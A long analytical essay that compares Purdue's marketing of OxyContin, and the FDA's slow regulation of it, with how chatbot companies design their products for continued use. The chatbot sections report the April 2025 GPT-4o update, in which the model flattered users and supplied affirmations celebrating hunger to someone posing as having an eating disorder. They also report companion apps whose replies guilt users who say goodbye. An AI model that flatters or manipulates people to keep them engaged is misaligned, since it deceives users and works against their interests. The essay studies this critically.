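*Opioids and Chronic Pain*, a review of the clinical evidence, reports a shift from prescription to illegal opioids. Deaths from prescription opioids rose from 6,500 in 1999 to 17,500 in 2011 and then levelled off. Deaths from illegal opioids rose from 7,000 in 2011 to 20,000 in 2015, and in 2019 they made up 73 per cent of the total. A lawyer for Purdue argued in 2018 that the company had sold a legal, regulated medicine and had no control over doctors who prescribed improperly or people who supplied street drugs.

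But the illegal drugs did not do equal damage everywhere. Alpert and colleagues find that until 2010, the only meaningful gap between their two groups of states was in deaths from the class of opioids that includes OxyContin. After Purdue introduced its harder-to-crush tablet that year, some users moved to heroin. A gap in heroin deaths then opened, although it was not statistically significant, and a sharp gap in deaths from fentanyl and similar drugs followed in 2014. If fentanyl reached some regions earlier than others, that might explain part of the later gap, but not the gap before 2010. The overall results also held when the economists allowed trends to differ by region.

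OxyContin and fentanyl can both be causes of the same death. Suppose someone became addicted to OxyContin, moved to heroin and died from a dose that contained fentanyl. That death might not have happened if either OxyContin or fentanyl had been absent. Because many deaths had more than one necessary cause, the shares of deaths attributed to each cause can add up to more than 100 per cent.

### Regions with older drug problems

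Kentucky, Virginia and West Virginia were among the first states to report abuse of OxyContin. All three include parts of Appalachia, a largely rural region where people had already misused oxycodone and other painkillers for years. Many areas there were also poor. In parts of Kentucky, a 20-milligram tablet that cost a patient about $2 could sell for as much as $25 on the street, so even people with a genuine prescription had reason to sell some of their tablets.

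This history helps explain why the abuse appeared first in Appalachia. It can't explain why deaths began to diverge across the country after 1996, because the triplicate states had higher overdose rates before then. But it may have made each additional prescription more dangerous where the problem already existed. Purdue's targeting would have added to that danger, because the company wanted its representatives to visit doctors who already prescribed a lot of opioids, and these regions had more of them.

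## How chatbots are designed and promoted for continued use

Purdue relied on sales representatives to keep doctors prescribing OxyContin. A chatbot company can encourage much of its product's continued use through the product itself, which can flatter users, remember personal details or ask a question just as someone is about to leave. Engagement is a measure of a product's success based on how often, how long and how persistently people use it. People return to products that help them, so engagement isn't in itself a sign of harm. The worry is that a company will keep people talking when they would be better off stopping. There is direct evidence of this in some companion apps, but much less in general assistants such as ChatGPT.

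### How engagement gets into a chatbot

Training chatbots on user approval is one route to continued use. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains how it trains the models in ChatGPT. It starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text, trains it on examples of good answers, and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. People who click the thumbs-up button can therefore influence how later versions talk to everyone.

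Memory and personality can also bring people back. A chatbot that remembers a user's job, family and worries saves the user from explaining them again, as they would have to with a competitor's chatbot. OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of its GPT-4o model within a year. OpenAI may have wanted to make leaving harder, but that is only an inference, since memory and a pleasant manner are useful anyway.

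The evidence of motive is better for notifications. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that Meta was training customisable chatbots to message users first, and that documents for the contractors doing the work stated that the aim was re-engagement and retention. Meta limited these messages to people who had sent a bot at least five messages in the previous two weeks.

A company's source of income affects what it wants from users. Advertisers pay for attention, so an app that carries advertisements earns more from longer sessions. Subscribers pay a flat fee, and each message costs the company money to answer, so it mainly needs them to renew. Many companion apps charge for premium features, and some also carry advertisements. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and said it did not optimise for time spent in the app.

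In October 2025 OpenAI set an internal goal of increasing ChatGPT's daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year, The New York Times reported the following month. The goal was in a memo that accompanied a warning to staff about intense competition from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. In August OpenAI had said publicly that it cared less about how long people spent on ChatGPT than about whether they had done what they came to do. It also said that it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. The October goal is consistent with that statement, because it concerns how many people return rather than how long they stay. But a count of returning users doesn't distinguish people who find ChatGPT useful from those who want to stop using it and can't.

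### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user approval distorting a chatbot is the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. It combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company later concluded that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

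A simplified example shows how this can happen without anyone wanting a flattering model. Suppose training scores each reply on quality and on approval, and combines them:

score = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval

Suppose training scores each reply on quality and approval, with a weight of *w* on approval and 1 − *w* on quality. The numbers in this example are invented, because OpenAI has not published its own. A frank reply gets 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. If *w* is 0.2, the frank reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.58. If *w* is 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65. The result flips when *w* passes about 0.43, so a modest change in the weights can reverse which kind of reply the training favours.

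OpenAI tested the update before release, and the results of its standard evaluations of behaviour generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the company was checking the model partly with the same kind of feedback that had distorted it. The New York Times later reported that users who received the new version were more likely to come back each day.

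None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update.

The new version of GPT‑4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an exchange, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it supplied them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of what had happened.

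By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The faulty update had been in use for five days at most.

In its first post, OpenAI attributed the problem to putting too much weight on short-term feedback. The software developer Willison (2025) criticised that post as "relatively thin", but praised the longer one of 2 May, in which OpenAI called the release "the wrong call". OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work.

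The episode is strong evidence that training on approval can make a chatbot worse for its users while the company's measures of success improve, but it is not evidence that OpenAI was trying to make people dependent. Most of the account comes from OpenAI, though the company had little to gain by inventing a story in which it overruled its own testers. The change was unusually easy to notice because it was large and sudden. If a model became slightly more flattering with each update, users might never notice enough of a difference to complain.

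### Companion apps that argue with a goodbye

Companion chatbots provide more direct evidence of engagement that works against the user's interests. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these apps do when a user tries to leave. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent contained a farewell, and the share rose above half in the longest conversations. An app can therefore often detect when a user wants to stop, especially a heavy user.

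The researchers then tested six popular apps, running 200 short conversations on each with GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges, they sent a goodbye from a prepared list and recorded the app's reply. Two of the researchers judged whether the reply was manipulative, for example if it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye.

| App | How it described itself | Income at the time | Manipulative replies |
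|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | "Free, Private, and Unrestricted AI character chats" | Advertisements and paid extras | 59.0% |
| Talkie | "Create Your AI-Powered Universe" | Advertisements and paid extras | 57.0% |
| Replika | "The AI companion who cares" | Paid extras | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | "Millions of user-created Characters and voices" | Paid extras | 26.5% |
| Chai | "Social AI platform" | Advertisements and paid extras | 13.5% |
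| Flourish | "24/7 Wellness Buddy" | Neither | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4 per cent. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies. That fits the idea that commercial incentives matter, but Chai carried advertisements and still had the lowest rate of the other five, so income alone doesn't explain the differences.

The replies also don't prove that anyone at these companies designed them to keep users. A language model playing a needy character could write "please don't leave" because fictional characters often say such things, and users create many of the characters on Character.AI. Still, each company could have found the pattern in its own product as easily as three outside researchers did, and the result for Flourish suggests that it is avoidable. Character.AI's message to people deleting their accounts is more clearly the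 company's choice. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes its warning that users would lose "the love that we shared".

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether manipulative replies keep people chatting in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each participant talked to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. They were randomly assigned to receive either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. The random assignment makes it possible to tell whether the replies caused people to stay longer.

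All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than a polite farewell did. After the polite farewell, participants stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. After the most effective reply, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds, which is 82 seconds longer, and sent 3.6 messages. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement is so high partly because people did almost nothing after a polite farewell.

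Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 per cent replied politely, as they might to a person. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, so a company that uses them may lose customers over time. None of the experiments followed people long enough to show whether such replies lead to dependence.

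### What heavy users report

In early 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of how ChatGPT affects its users. In one, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional content, such as signs of loneliness or affection, without people reading them. They focused on ChatGPT's voice mode and compared a random sample of its users with heavy users, who had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. They also received 4,076 survey replies.

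Most of the conversations were neutral or practical, and a small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. In the survey, heavy users were slightly more likely than other users to regard ChatGPT as a friend, though only a minority of either group did. They were also slightly more likely to be upset by changes in its voice or personality. The survey reached only people who chose to answer a pop-up on the website, and the classifiers covered only English.

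An average can look reassuring when a problem is confined to a few people. ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users at the time, so if one in a thousand had developed an unhealthy attachment, that would have been more than 400,000 people. The study couldn't estimate how many users had, because it deliberately selected heavy users of one feature. OpenAI has the data to make a better estimate, and outsiders would need its cooperation to do the same.

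In the other study, a randomised trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers assigned them to text or to one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used ChatGPT more each day ended with more loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, and socialised less. Many news reports presented this as the main result.

Participants in the trial chose how much to use ChatGPT, and lonely people may have talked to it for longer. The finding about heavy use is therefore a correlation, like one from a survey. The trial can show whether voice has different effects from text, but it had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it. Phang and colleagues report that voice was associated with better wellbeing after they adjusted for time spent, while people who were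 lonely at the start tended to do worse.

In a much larger survey, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 15,925 of them according to Век's *Исследование* (2026). Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that a third had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier. The researchers warn that they, too, can't tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both.

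In the Gallup results, about 93 per cent of these young people had at least one strong friendship in person, and in most countries the most common rating of an AI companion was middling. These findings don't support the idea that most of them have replaced their friends with chatbots. Ratings varied a lot between countries. Almost half of Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12 per cent in Poland.

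404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes a study that surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. Those who increased their chatbot use were slightly more isolated later, and those who became more isolated went on to use chatbots slightly more. The two associations were about the same size. Dunigan Folk, one of the researchers, would not call this a spiral, since a third factor such as a divorce or a move could cause both changes.

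According to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), a paper in Nature Human Behaviour found the lowest wellbeing among users who confided most in companion chatbots, particularly those with few people to talk to. SmarterArticles concludes that confiding in a machine does harm, but the pattern would look the same if people in distress with nobody else to tell were the most likely to confide in a chatbot.

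### Trials that changed what people did

Researchers can deal with this problem by taking chatbots away from people who already use them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to do so for one day. Software blocked more than 30 AI assistants.

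The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about 0.1 of a standard deviation. That would move an average participant from the 50th to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. The 14-day group also had more in-person contact and felt better supported. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 of a standard deviation, though only 442 people answered that survey. The break had no significant effect on mood or wider psychological wellbeing.

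Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84 per cent of participants, and the break's effect on loneliness was no larger among those who used it longer each day. Some reported that during the break they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to AI. Ordinary use may therefore make people slightly lonelier by replacing small encounters, even if the company has not designed anything to be habit-forming. However, participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, and some may have expected a break from technology to do them good. Everyone had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it.

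A trial at the University of British Columbia assigned 300 first-semester students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: exchange messages with a student they did not know, talk to a supportive chatbot, or write one sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9 per cent among those who texted a student and by about 2 per cent in both the chatbot and journal groups. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, points out in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* that students have many chances to meet people. AI companions might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone.

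These trials are much better evidence than surveys, and they suggest small average effects. But, like Purdue's 24-day trial, they were too short to show what happens after a year, and the study that lasted a year can't show cause and effect.

### Promises about wellbeing

Some people find chatbots comforting, and companies sell companion products on that basis. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports that Replika's marketing calls it a "friend who always listens". The study it covers found that using Replika could reduce loneliness, and earlier work by De Freitas and colleagues also found relief from loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. In Phang and colleagues' survey, both heavy users and others credited ChatGPT with helping them through difficult situations. Ruo-Ning Li, who worked on the trial with students, told 404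 Media that people feel better immediately after talking to a chatbot, but that this is easy to achieve and may not last.

Companies can therefore fairly claim that a companion chatbot relieves loneliness straight after a conversation, but this doesn't show that it reduces loneliness over months or acts in the user's interests. Replika's slogan called it a companion "who cares", yet 31 per cent of its replies to users' goodbyes were manipulative. Such a slogan is harder to disprove than Purdue's claim that opioids caused addiction in less than 1 per cent of patients, because nobody can say exactly what result would make it false.

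Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made the appeal to lonely people explicit in a podcast interview in April 2025. He said that the average American had fewer than three friends and wanted many more, and suggested that AI could help fill the gap, though he acknowledged that it probably wouldn't replace in-person friendships. The market is already large. A survey in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet had significant emotional or social involvement with AI.

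The evidence that young people use companion products is stronger than the evidence that companies target them with advertisements because they are lonely. But companies have chosen to let young people use these products. Character.AI allowed teenagers aged 13 and over to have open-ended conversations with its characters until November 2025, when it ended these conversations for everyone under 18.

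On 14 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that the company had restricted ChatGPT out of caution about mental health. He said it had now "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues", but gave no evidence for this in the post. He said OpenAI would relax the restrictions in most cases and allow verified adults to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT.

On 27 October, OpenAI published estimates that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With about 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. The estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused these problems, which are also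 common among people who never use it.

OpenAI also reported that 91 per cent of its newest model's replies in difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm met the company's standards, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. In those about emotional reliance, the figure rose from 50 to 97 per cent. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 clinicians, but it wrote the standards and chose the test conversations. When clinicians rated the same replies, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

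Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, responded the next day in a New York Times essay. He argued that the public should not have to take the company's word that it had dealt with the problem, and challenged OpenAI to "prove it." He noted that the company had given rates for only one period, with no earlier rates for comparison, and he wanted it to publish such figures regularly.

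Adler's objection is sound, because showing that a problem has been reduced requires figures from before and after. OpenAI's test results compare two models and support the narrower claim that the newer one gives better replies to difficult prompts, but they can't show that fewer users came to harm. Still, OpenAI published a count of possible harm among its users within two weeks of making its claim, while Purdue repeated its 1 per cent figure for years without testing it.

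### Is "addiction" the right word?

Some researchers apply the word "addiction" to behaviour as well as to drugs, and look for six features that the psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed:

- the activity dominates a person's thoughts
- it changes their mood
- they need more of it for the same effect
- they feel bad when they stop
- it conflicts with the rest of their life
- they relapse after trying to cut down

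Shen and colleagues studied 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums and describe three types of chatbot addiction. Some users escape into role-play, some treat the chatbot as a friend or partner, and some can't stop asking questions and following up the answers. They argue that in all three types, users get exactly what they want with almost no effort. Users also reported conflict with other parts of their lives and relapses after trying to stop. The methods people found helpful differed by type. For role-players, replacing the chatbot with another activity seemed to work better.

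These accounts are good evidence that some people feel unable to stop and believe that chatbots are damaging their lives. They can't show how common this is, because the researchers searched for people who were already discussing addiction. The match with Griffiths's list is also less impressive because the search looked for posts that fitted existing definitions of behavioural addiction. Nobody examined the users, so some may have been describing a bad habit or a symptom of depression.

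Critics of the term argue that there is too little evidence that people suffer serious consequences or become unable to function, and they worry about treating an ordinary activity as a disease. Psychiatrists have had the same argument about video games. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gaming disorder, which involves impaired control, giving gaming priority over other activities and continuing despite harm, usually for at least 12 months. The American manual of mental disorders lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study, with a threshold of at least five of nine symptoms within a year. Neither includes a diagnosis for chatbot use.

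Much of the disagreement is about how severe a problem must be to count as addiction. Neither long hours of use nor sadness when a favourite chatbot changes is enough on its own. A person who has repeatedly tried to stop and is losing sleep, work or friends would meet the ordinary definition of compulsive use despite harm, whether or not a diagnostic manual lists the condition. Such people evidently exist, but no study has counted them reliably. The studies of loneliness don't show how many people are addicted either, because a chatbot could make many people slightly lonelier without addicting any of them.

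### How a chatbot differs from a drug

A large enough dose of an opioid can kill a person in good mental health by slowing their breathing. Chatbots have no equivalent of this kind of overdose. A chatbot can still contribute to a death through what it writes, as several bereaved families allege in court, but that danger depends on the content of the conversation and the state of the person reading it. The hours people spend with chatbots are therefore a much weaker guide to likely deaths than the number of opioid tablets a state receives.

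People can use a chatbot without going through a prescriber. Purdue had to persuade doctors, some of whom refused, and a careful doctor could limit the dose or stop the treatment. A chatbot user can start at once, often for free, and talk all night without anyone else knowing. But unlike Purdue, which never saw its patients, a chatbot company has a record of nearly every conversation. Phang and colleagues used classifiers to show that a company can search those records for signs of distress or dependence without anyone reading them.

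A company can also change a chatbot overnight. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days, whereas Purdue took 14 years to make OxyContin harder to crush. But changing a product people depend on can hurt them. Some OxyContin users moved to heroin after the 2010 reformulation. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users described something like grief. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that it quickly restored the old model for paying customers. Nobody has shown that these chatbot changes led to harm on the scale of the harm from heroin.

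Evidence about chatbots also goes out of date because the products change so often. Phang and colleagues surveyed ChatGPT users in November 2024, and OpenAI has replaced the models those users had several times since. OxyContin tablets were the same drug in 1999 as in 1997, so a study of the earlier tablets applied to the later ones.

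## Why drug regulators were slow to act

OxyContin's slow-release design stayed the same from 1996 to 2010, so regulators had years to learn what the tablets did and to correct what Purdue could claim about them. They also had far more power over the drug than any American agency has over a chatbot. Yet the sentence that most helped Purdue's sales force stayed on the label for more than five years.

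### The sentence on the 1995 label

*Declaration of Christopher J. Stanley* (2019), filed with a Utah agency on behalf of Richard Sackler, one of Purdue's owners, includes a copy of the original OxyContin label. The label describes OxyContin as having "an abuse liability similar to morphine" and oxycodone products as common targets for drug abusers. It also states that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". It is unclear who believed this, and "a drug" could mean any drug, but a sales representative could repeat the sentence to doctors as a statement the FDA had approved. Dan Spyker, a former FDA medical officer, described the industry's rule as "if it ain't in the label it ain't in the launch" in Marketplace's *How one sentence helped set off the opioid crisis* (2017).

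The sentence was based on a theory that people who misuse drugs tend to want the rush they get when a drug reaches the brain quickly, so a drug that arrives slowly should appeal to them less. In Marketplace's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Response* (2017), Purdue cites six publications to support this. One, from 1993, suggested that people might abuse slow-release opioids less than other opioids, but at least three of the others compared anti-anxiety drugs.

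The theory is reasonable for a tablet swallowed whole. But crushing the tablet releases 12 hours' worth of oxycodone at once, so by the same reasoning OxyContin should have been more attractive than an ordinary tablet.

The FDA also relied on the record of MS Contin, Purdue's slow-release morphine. Jenkins (2002), who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told a Senate committee that Purdue had sold it for many years without significant reports of abuse. This was weak evidence about OxyContin, because Purdue had at first promoted MS Contin for cancer pain and planned to sell OxyContin to a much larger and healthier group of patients. The record may also have been worse than the FDA thought. Alabama Public Radio's *What Did Big Pharma Executives Know About The Opioid Crisis?* (2018) reports that a Justice Department investigation found Purdue executives knew MS Contin and OxyContin were addictive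 but advertised them as less so than rival painkillers. This matters for the approval only if the company knew of abuse of MS Contin before December 1995 and kept it from the FDA.

Nobody had tested the claim on OxyContin itself. Robert Reder, formerly Purdue's vice president of medical affairs, testified in 2003 that the company had never compared the drug's abuse potential with that of ordinary oxycodone. He said this was unnecessary because both were in Schedule II and the law already recognised the danger. That was a poor reason to skip the test while using a label that suggested the danger was lower, though it would have justified saying nothing about abuse beyond the Schedule II warning.

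### Who wrote it?

Marketplace got a judge's permission to read files from West Virginia's 2001 lawsuit against Purdue, some of which had been sealed for 13 years. A draft label from December 1994 does not contain the sentence. In March 1995 Purdue received the focus group report that advised it to avoid triplicate states. The report also recommended clinical studies, because proof that people were less likely to abuse OxyContin could "dramatically" raise long-term sales for non-cancer pain. Purdue did not run those studies before the launch. By August 1995 the sentence was among the tracked changes in a draft that Purdue sent back to the FDA.

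The order of events suggests that Purdue wanted the claim for marketing and found a way to get it without the studies. Purdue denies this and says that the FDA suggested the sentence. Reder also testified that the FDA suggested it, "as best I can recall". In another deposition, he acknowledged writing the words "delayed absorption" in a draft, but thought he had done so while on the phone with the FDA. Curtis Wright, who led the FDA's review, testified that he did not remember who wrote the sentence and called it "an extremely weak statement about a class of drugs". The agency's reply, in Marketplace's *FDA statement on The Uncertain Hour's OxyContin episode* (2017), does not address who wrote it.

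The tracked changes don't show whose idea the claim was, because a Purdue employee taking dictation from the FDA would have left the same marks as one inserting the company's idea. This matters little for judging the FDA's competence, since the agency accepted a claim that nobody had tested, and Spyker told Marketplace that it can have any label it wants, whatever the company says. It matters much more for an accusation of capture, which requires that the industry's efforts produced the decision.

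More cautious wording was available. Egilman, Collins and colleagues point out that the American label of OraMorph SR, a rival slow-release morphine, acknowledged the risk of addiction more plainly. OxyContin's Austrian label limited the drug to severe pain and advised brief treatment for non-cancer pain. Two of these writers have consulted on opioid lawsuits for patients or counties, and the group sometimes overstates its case. For example, they write that Purdue's labelling from 1997 to 2001 listed no withdrawal symptoms, but the 1995 label lists more than a dozen.

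### What the FDA knew about crushed tablets

Jenkins told the Senate committee in February 2002 that the FDA had not anticipated, "nor did anyone suggest," that crushing the tablets to inject or snort them would become widespread. Caitlin Esch, who investigated the court files for Marketplace, found that an FDA toxicologist had asked in 1993 for tests of how addictive crushed tablets were. Purdue rejected the request, and Wright sided with the company.

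Both accounts can be literally true, because a toxicologist can ask for a test without predicting an epidemic. But the request shows that, more than two years before the approval, someone at the FDA thought crushing was worth investigating. Senators who heard only Jenkins's testimony could reasonably have concluded that no one had thought of the danger.

The 1995 label also shows that the FDA had thought about misuse. It warns that broken, chewed or crushed tablets could release a potentially toxic dose, and that injecting the contents could kill tissue and damage the lungs. These warnings are hard to reconcile with GAO's 2003 statement that the FDA had not recognised that someone could defeat the slow release by dissolving and injecting the drug. The FDA seems to have known that people could misuse the tablets this way without knowing how many would.

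The warning against crushing may even have helped people misuse the drug, because it showed how to release the whole dose. But such warnings were customary on slow-release drugs of this class, and leaving this one out would have endangered patients who had trouble swallowing tablets and crushed them instead.

### Curtis Wright's move to Purdue

According to Egilman and colleagues, Wright told Purdue in March 1993 that others at the FDA considered OxyContin unsuitable for osteoarthritis and would not even approve a plan to test it on patients with that condition. He suggested that Purdue rewrite the plan to present the patients as a model for studying pain in general rather than as the people the drug was meant to treat. Purdue ran the study and later used it to market OxyContin for arthritis.

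After approving OxyContin, Wright left the FDA and worked briefly for another drug company. He joined Purdue in 1998, about two years after OxyContin's launch. His first-year pay was at least $379,000, roughly three times his previous salary, according to a 2006 Justice Department memo that became public in 2019. The New Yorker's *Purdue Pharma and the Sackler Family's Plan to Keep Its Billions* reports that prosecutors found "significant impropriety" in how he had handled the application and described his dealings with Purdue as "informal in nature".

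In a 2018 deposition quoted in Bustle's *Former FDA Official Dr. Curtis Wright Defended His OxyContin Approval*, Wright said he had never discussed joining Purdue while he was at the FDA. He said a recruiter had phoned his home and his wife had persuaded him to take the call. He told Esquire in 2017 that people generally believed slow-release drugs were harder to abuse, and that the abuse shocked both the government and Purdue. He also said that leading pain specialists, rather than Purdue, had told doctors they were prescribing too few opioids. The Cinemaholic's *Curtis Wright* notes that he has never been indicted, so no criminal court has tested the prosecutors' claims about him.

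Taking a job at Purdue proves little by itself, because such moves are common. Mezher (2016), in *FDA and the Public Interest*, reports that more than a quarter of the FDA's reviewers of cancer and blood drugs left to work or consult for the industry between 2001 and 2010. Those reviewers worked in a different part of the agency and in a later decade, but the figure shows that an honest reviewer might well have made the same move. Spyker also went to work for Purdue, though he had not handled OxyContin at the FDA.

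The 1993 advice is more troubling because it came while Wright was responsible for judging the drug. Reviewers do help companies design studies, which can spare patients useless trials, but if the account is right, Wright told Purdue how to get around his own colleagues' objection. Evidence of a job offer or promise before December 1995 would make the case against him much stronger. Wright denies any such conversation.

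### Checking advertisements after doctors had seen them

Once OxyContin was on sale, the FDA had much less control over what Purdue told doctors than over the drug's label. Companies had to send the agency their promotional material when they first used it, but the law generally barred the FDA from requiring approval beforehand. In 2001 the agency received about 34,000 items and 230 complaints, and it had about 39 staff positions for checking the promotion of every drug in the country. That is nearly 900 items per position, or three or four every working day.

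The FDA's response times varied enormously.

| What the FDA had to correct | When it appeared | What the FDA did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "delayed absorption" sentence | Approved December 1995 | Removed it in July 2001 | Over five and a half years |
| Arthritis advertisement | May 2000 | Sent an untitled letter that month | One week |
| Second version of a promotional video | Sent to the FDA in February 2001 | Reviewed it in October 2002 | 20 months |
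| Two advertisements that played down fatal risks | Autumn 2002 | Sent a warning letter in January 2003 | Three and a half months |

In May 2000, the FDA sent Purdue an untitled letter, the milder of its two kinds of written reprimand, about an advertisement in the New England Journal of Medicine. The advertisement implied that Purdue had studied OxyContin in all types of arthritis and that doctors could use it as a first treatment. Purdue withdrew it. The FDA made no public finding about the rest of the campaign, although sales representatives were telling doctors much the same thing in person. The agency had no text of those conversations to review.

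Purdue began distributing its video *I Got My Life Back* in 1998 without submitting it to the FDA, which the company later called an oversight. It submitted a second version in February 2001, which the FDA reviewed only after GAO asked about it. The agency concluded that the video appeared to make unsubstantiated claims and to minimise the drug's risks. By that time Purdue had stopped distributing it, but nobody had collected the copies already in doctors' offices. The FDA never reviewed either version of a follow-up video for possible violations, citing limited resources.

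The FDA's January 2003 letter was more serious. Purdue's advertisements had not prominently displayed the potentially fatal risks in the new boxed warning, and the FDA wrote that the advertisements "grossly overstate the safety profile" of OxyContin. Purdue had to publish a corrected version that drew attention to the letter.

A lack of staff only partly explains why the second letter took so much longer than the first. The House Committee on Government Reform's *FDA Enforcement Actions Against False and Misleading Prescription Drug Advertisements Declined* (2004) counted an average of 95 enforcement letters a year about drug advertising in 1999 and 2000, but only 24 in 2003. The number of items the FDA reviewed rose in 2003. According to the report, the apparent cause of the fall in letters was a requirement, in place since November 2001, that the agency's chief counsel approve each one.

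Democratic staff wrote the report for Henry Waxman, a critic of the Bush administration, and it compares that administration unfavourably with its Democratic predecessor. The counts are still useful, because they show that a change in procedure can weaken enforcement without any change in the law or staff numbers. They are not evidence that drug companies asked for the change.

### From the first reports to the boxed warning

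Much of the delay in correcting the label came before the FDA knew that anything was wrong. Jenkins told senators that the first reports of widespread abuse reached the agency in about 2000. In February 2000 the federal prosecutor in Maine, Jay McCloskey, warned Purdue that people across the state were abusing the drug. Purdue may have known much earlier. Democracy Now!'s *Origins of the Opioid Epidemic* reports that, according to the Justice Department, the company learned as early as 1996 that people were crushing and snorting the tablets.

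The government's data on drug abuse arrived late and came mostly from cities, so they were unlikely to reveal the problem sooner. The five-year delay is therefore poor evidence that the FDA ignored warnings, but the agency had approved an untested claim about abuse with no reliable way to find out whether it was false. By the end of 2000, pharmacies and other suppliers had dispensed about 12.6 million OxyContin prescriptions.

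In April 2001, FDA officials met with Purdue. Sharon Hertz, a medical reviewer, said the approved use, moderate to severe pain lasting "more than a few days", was broad and might not describe the right patients. She thought a boxed warning about overdose, abuse and death might be appropriate. According to the minutes, Purdue was willing to change the label but hoped the FDA would apply the same demands to every opioid, because it feared people would think OxyContin was different. An FDA official replied that OxyContin was the immediate concern and other drugs would follow. Purdue also wanted the discussion kept confidential.

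The revised label came out in July 2001, about 17 months after McCloskey's warning. It dropped the "delayed absorption" sentence and moved the statement that OxyContin's abuse liability was similar to morphine's into the boxed warning, along with stronger wording about crushing. The 1995 warning that a crushed tablet "could lead to" a potentially toxic dose became a warning that it "leads to" a potentially fatal one. OxyContin was now approved for pain that needed round-the-clock treatment "for an extended period of time".

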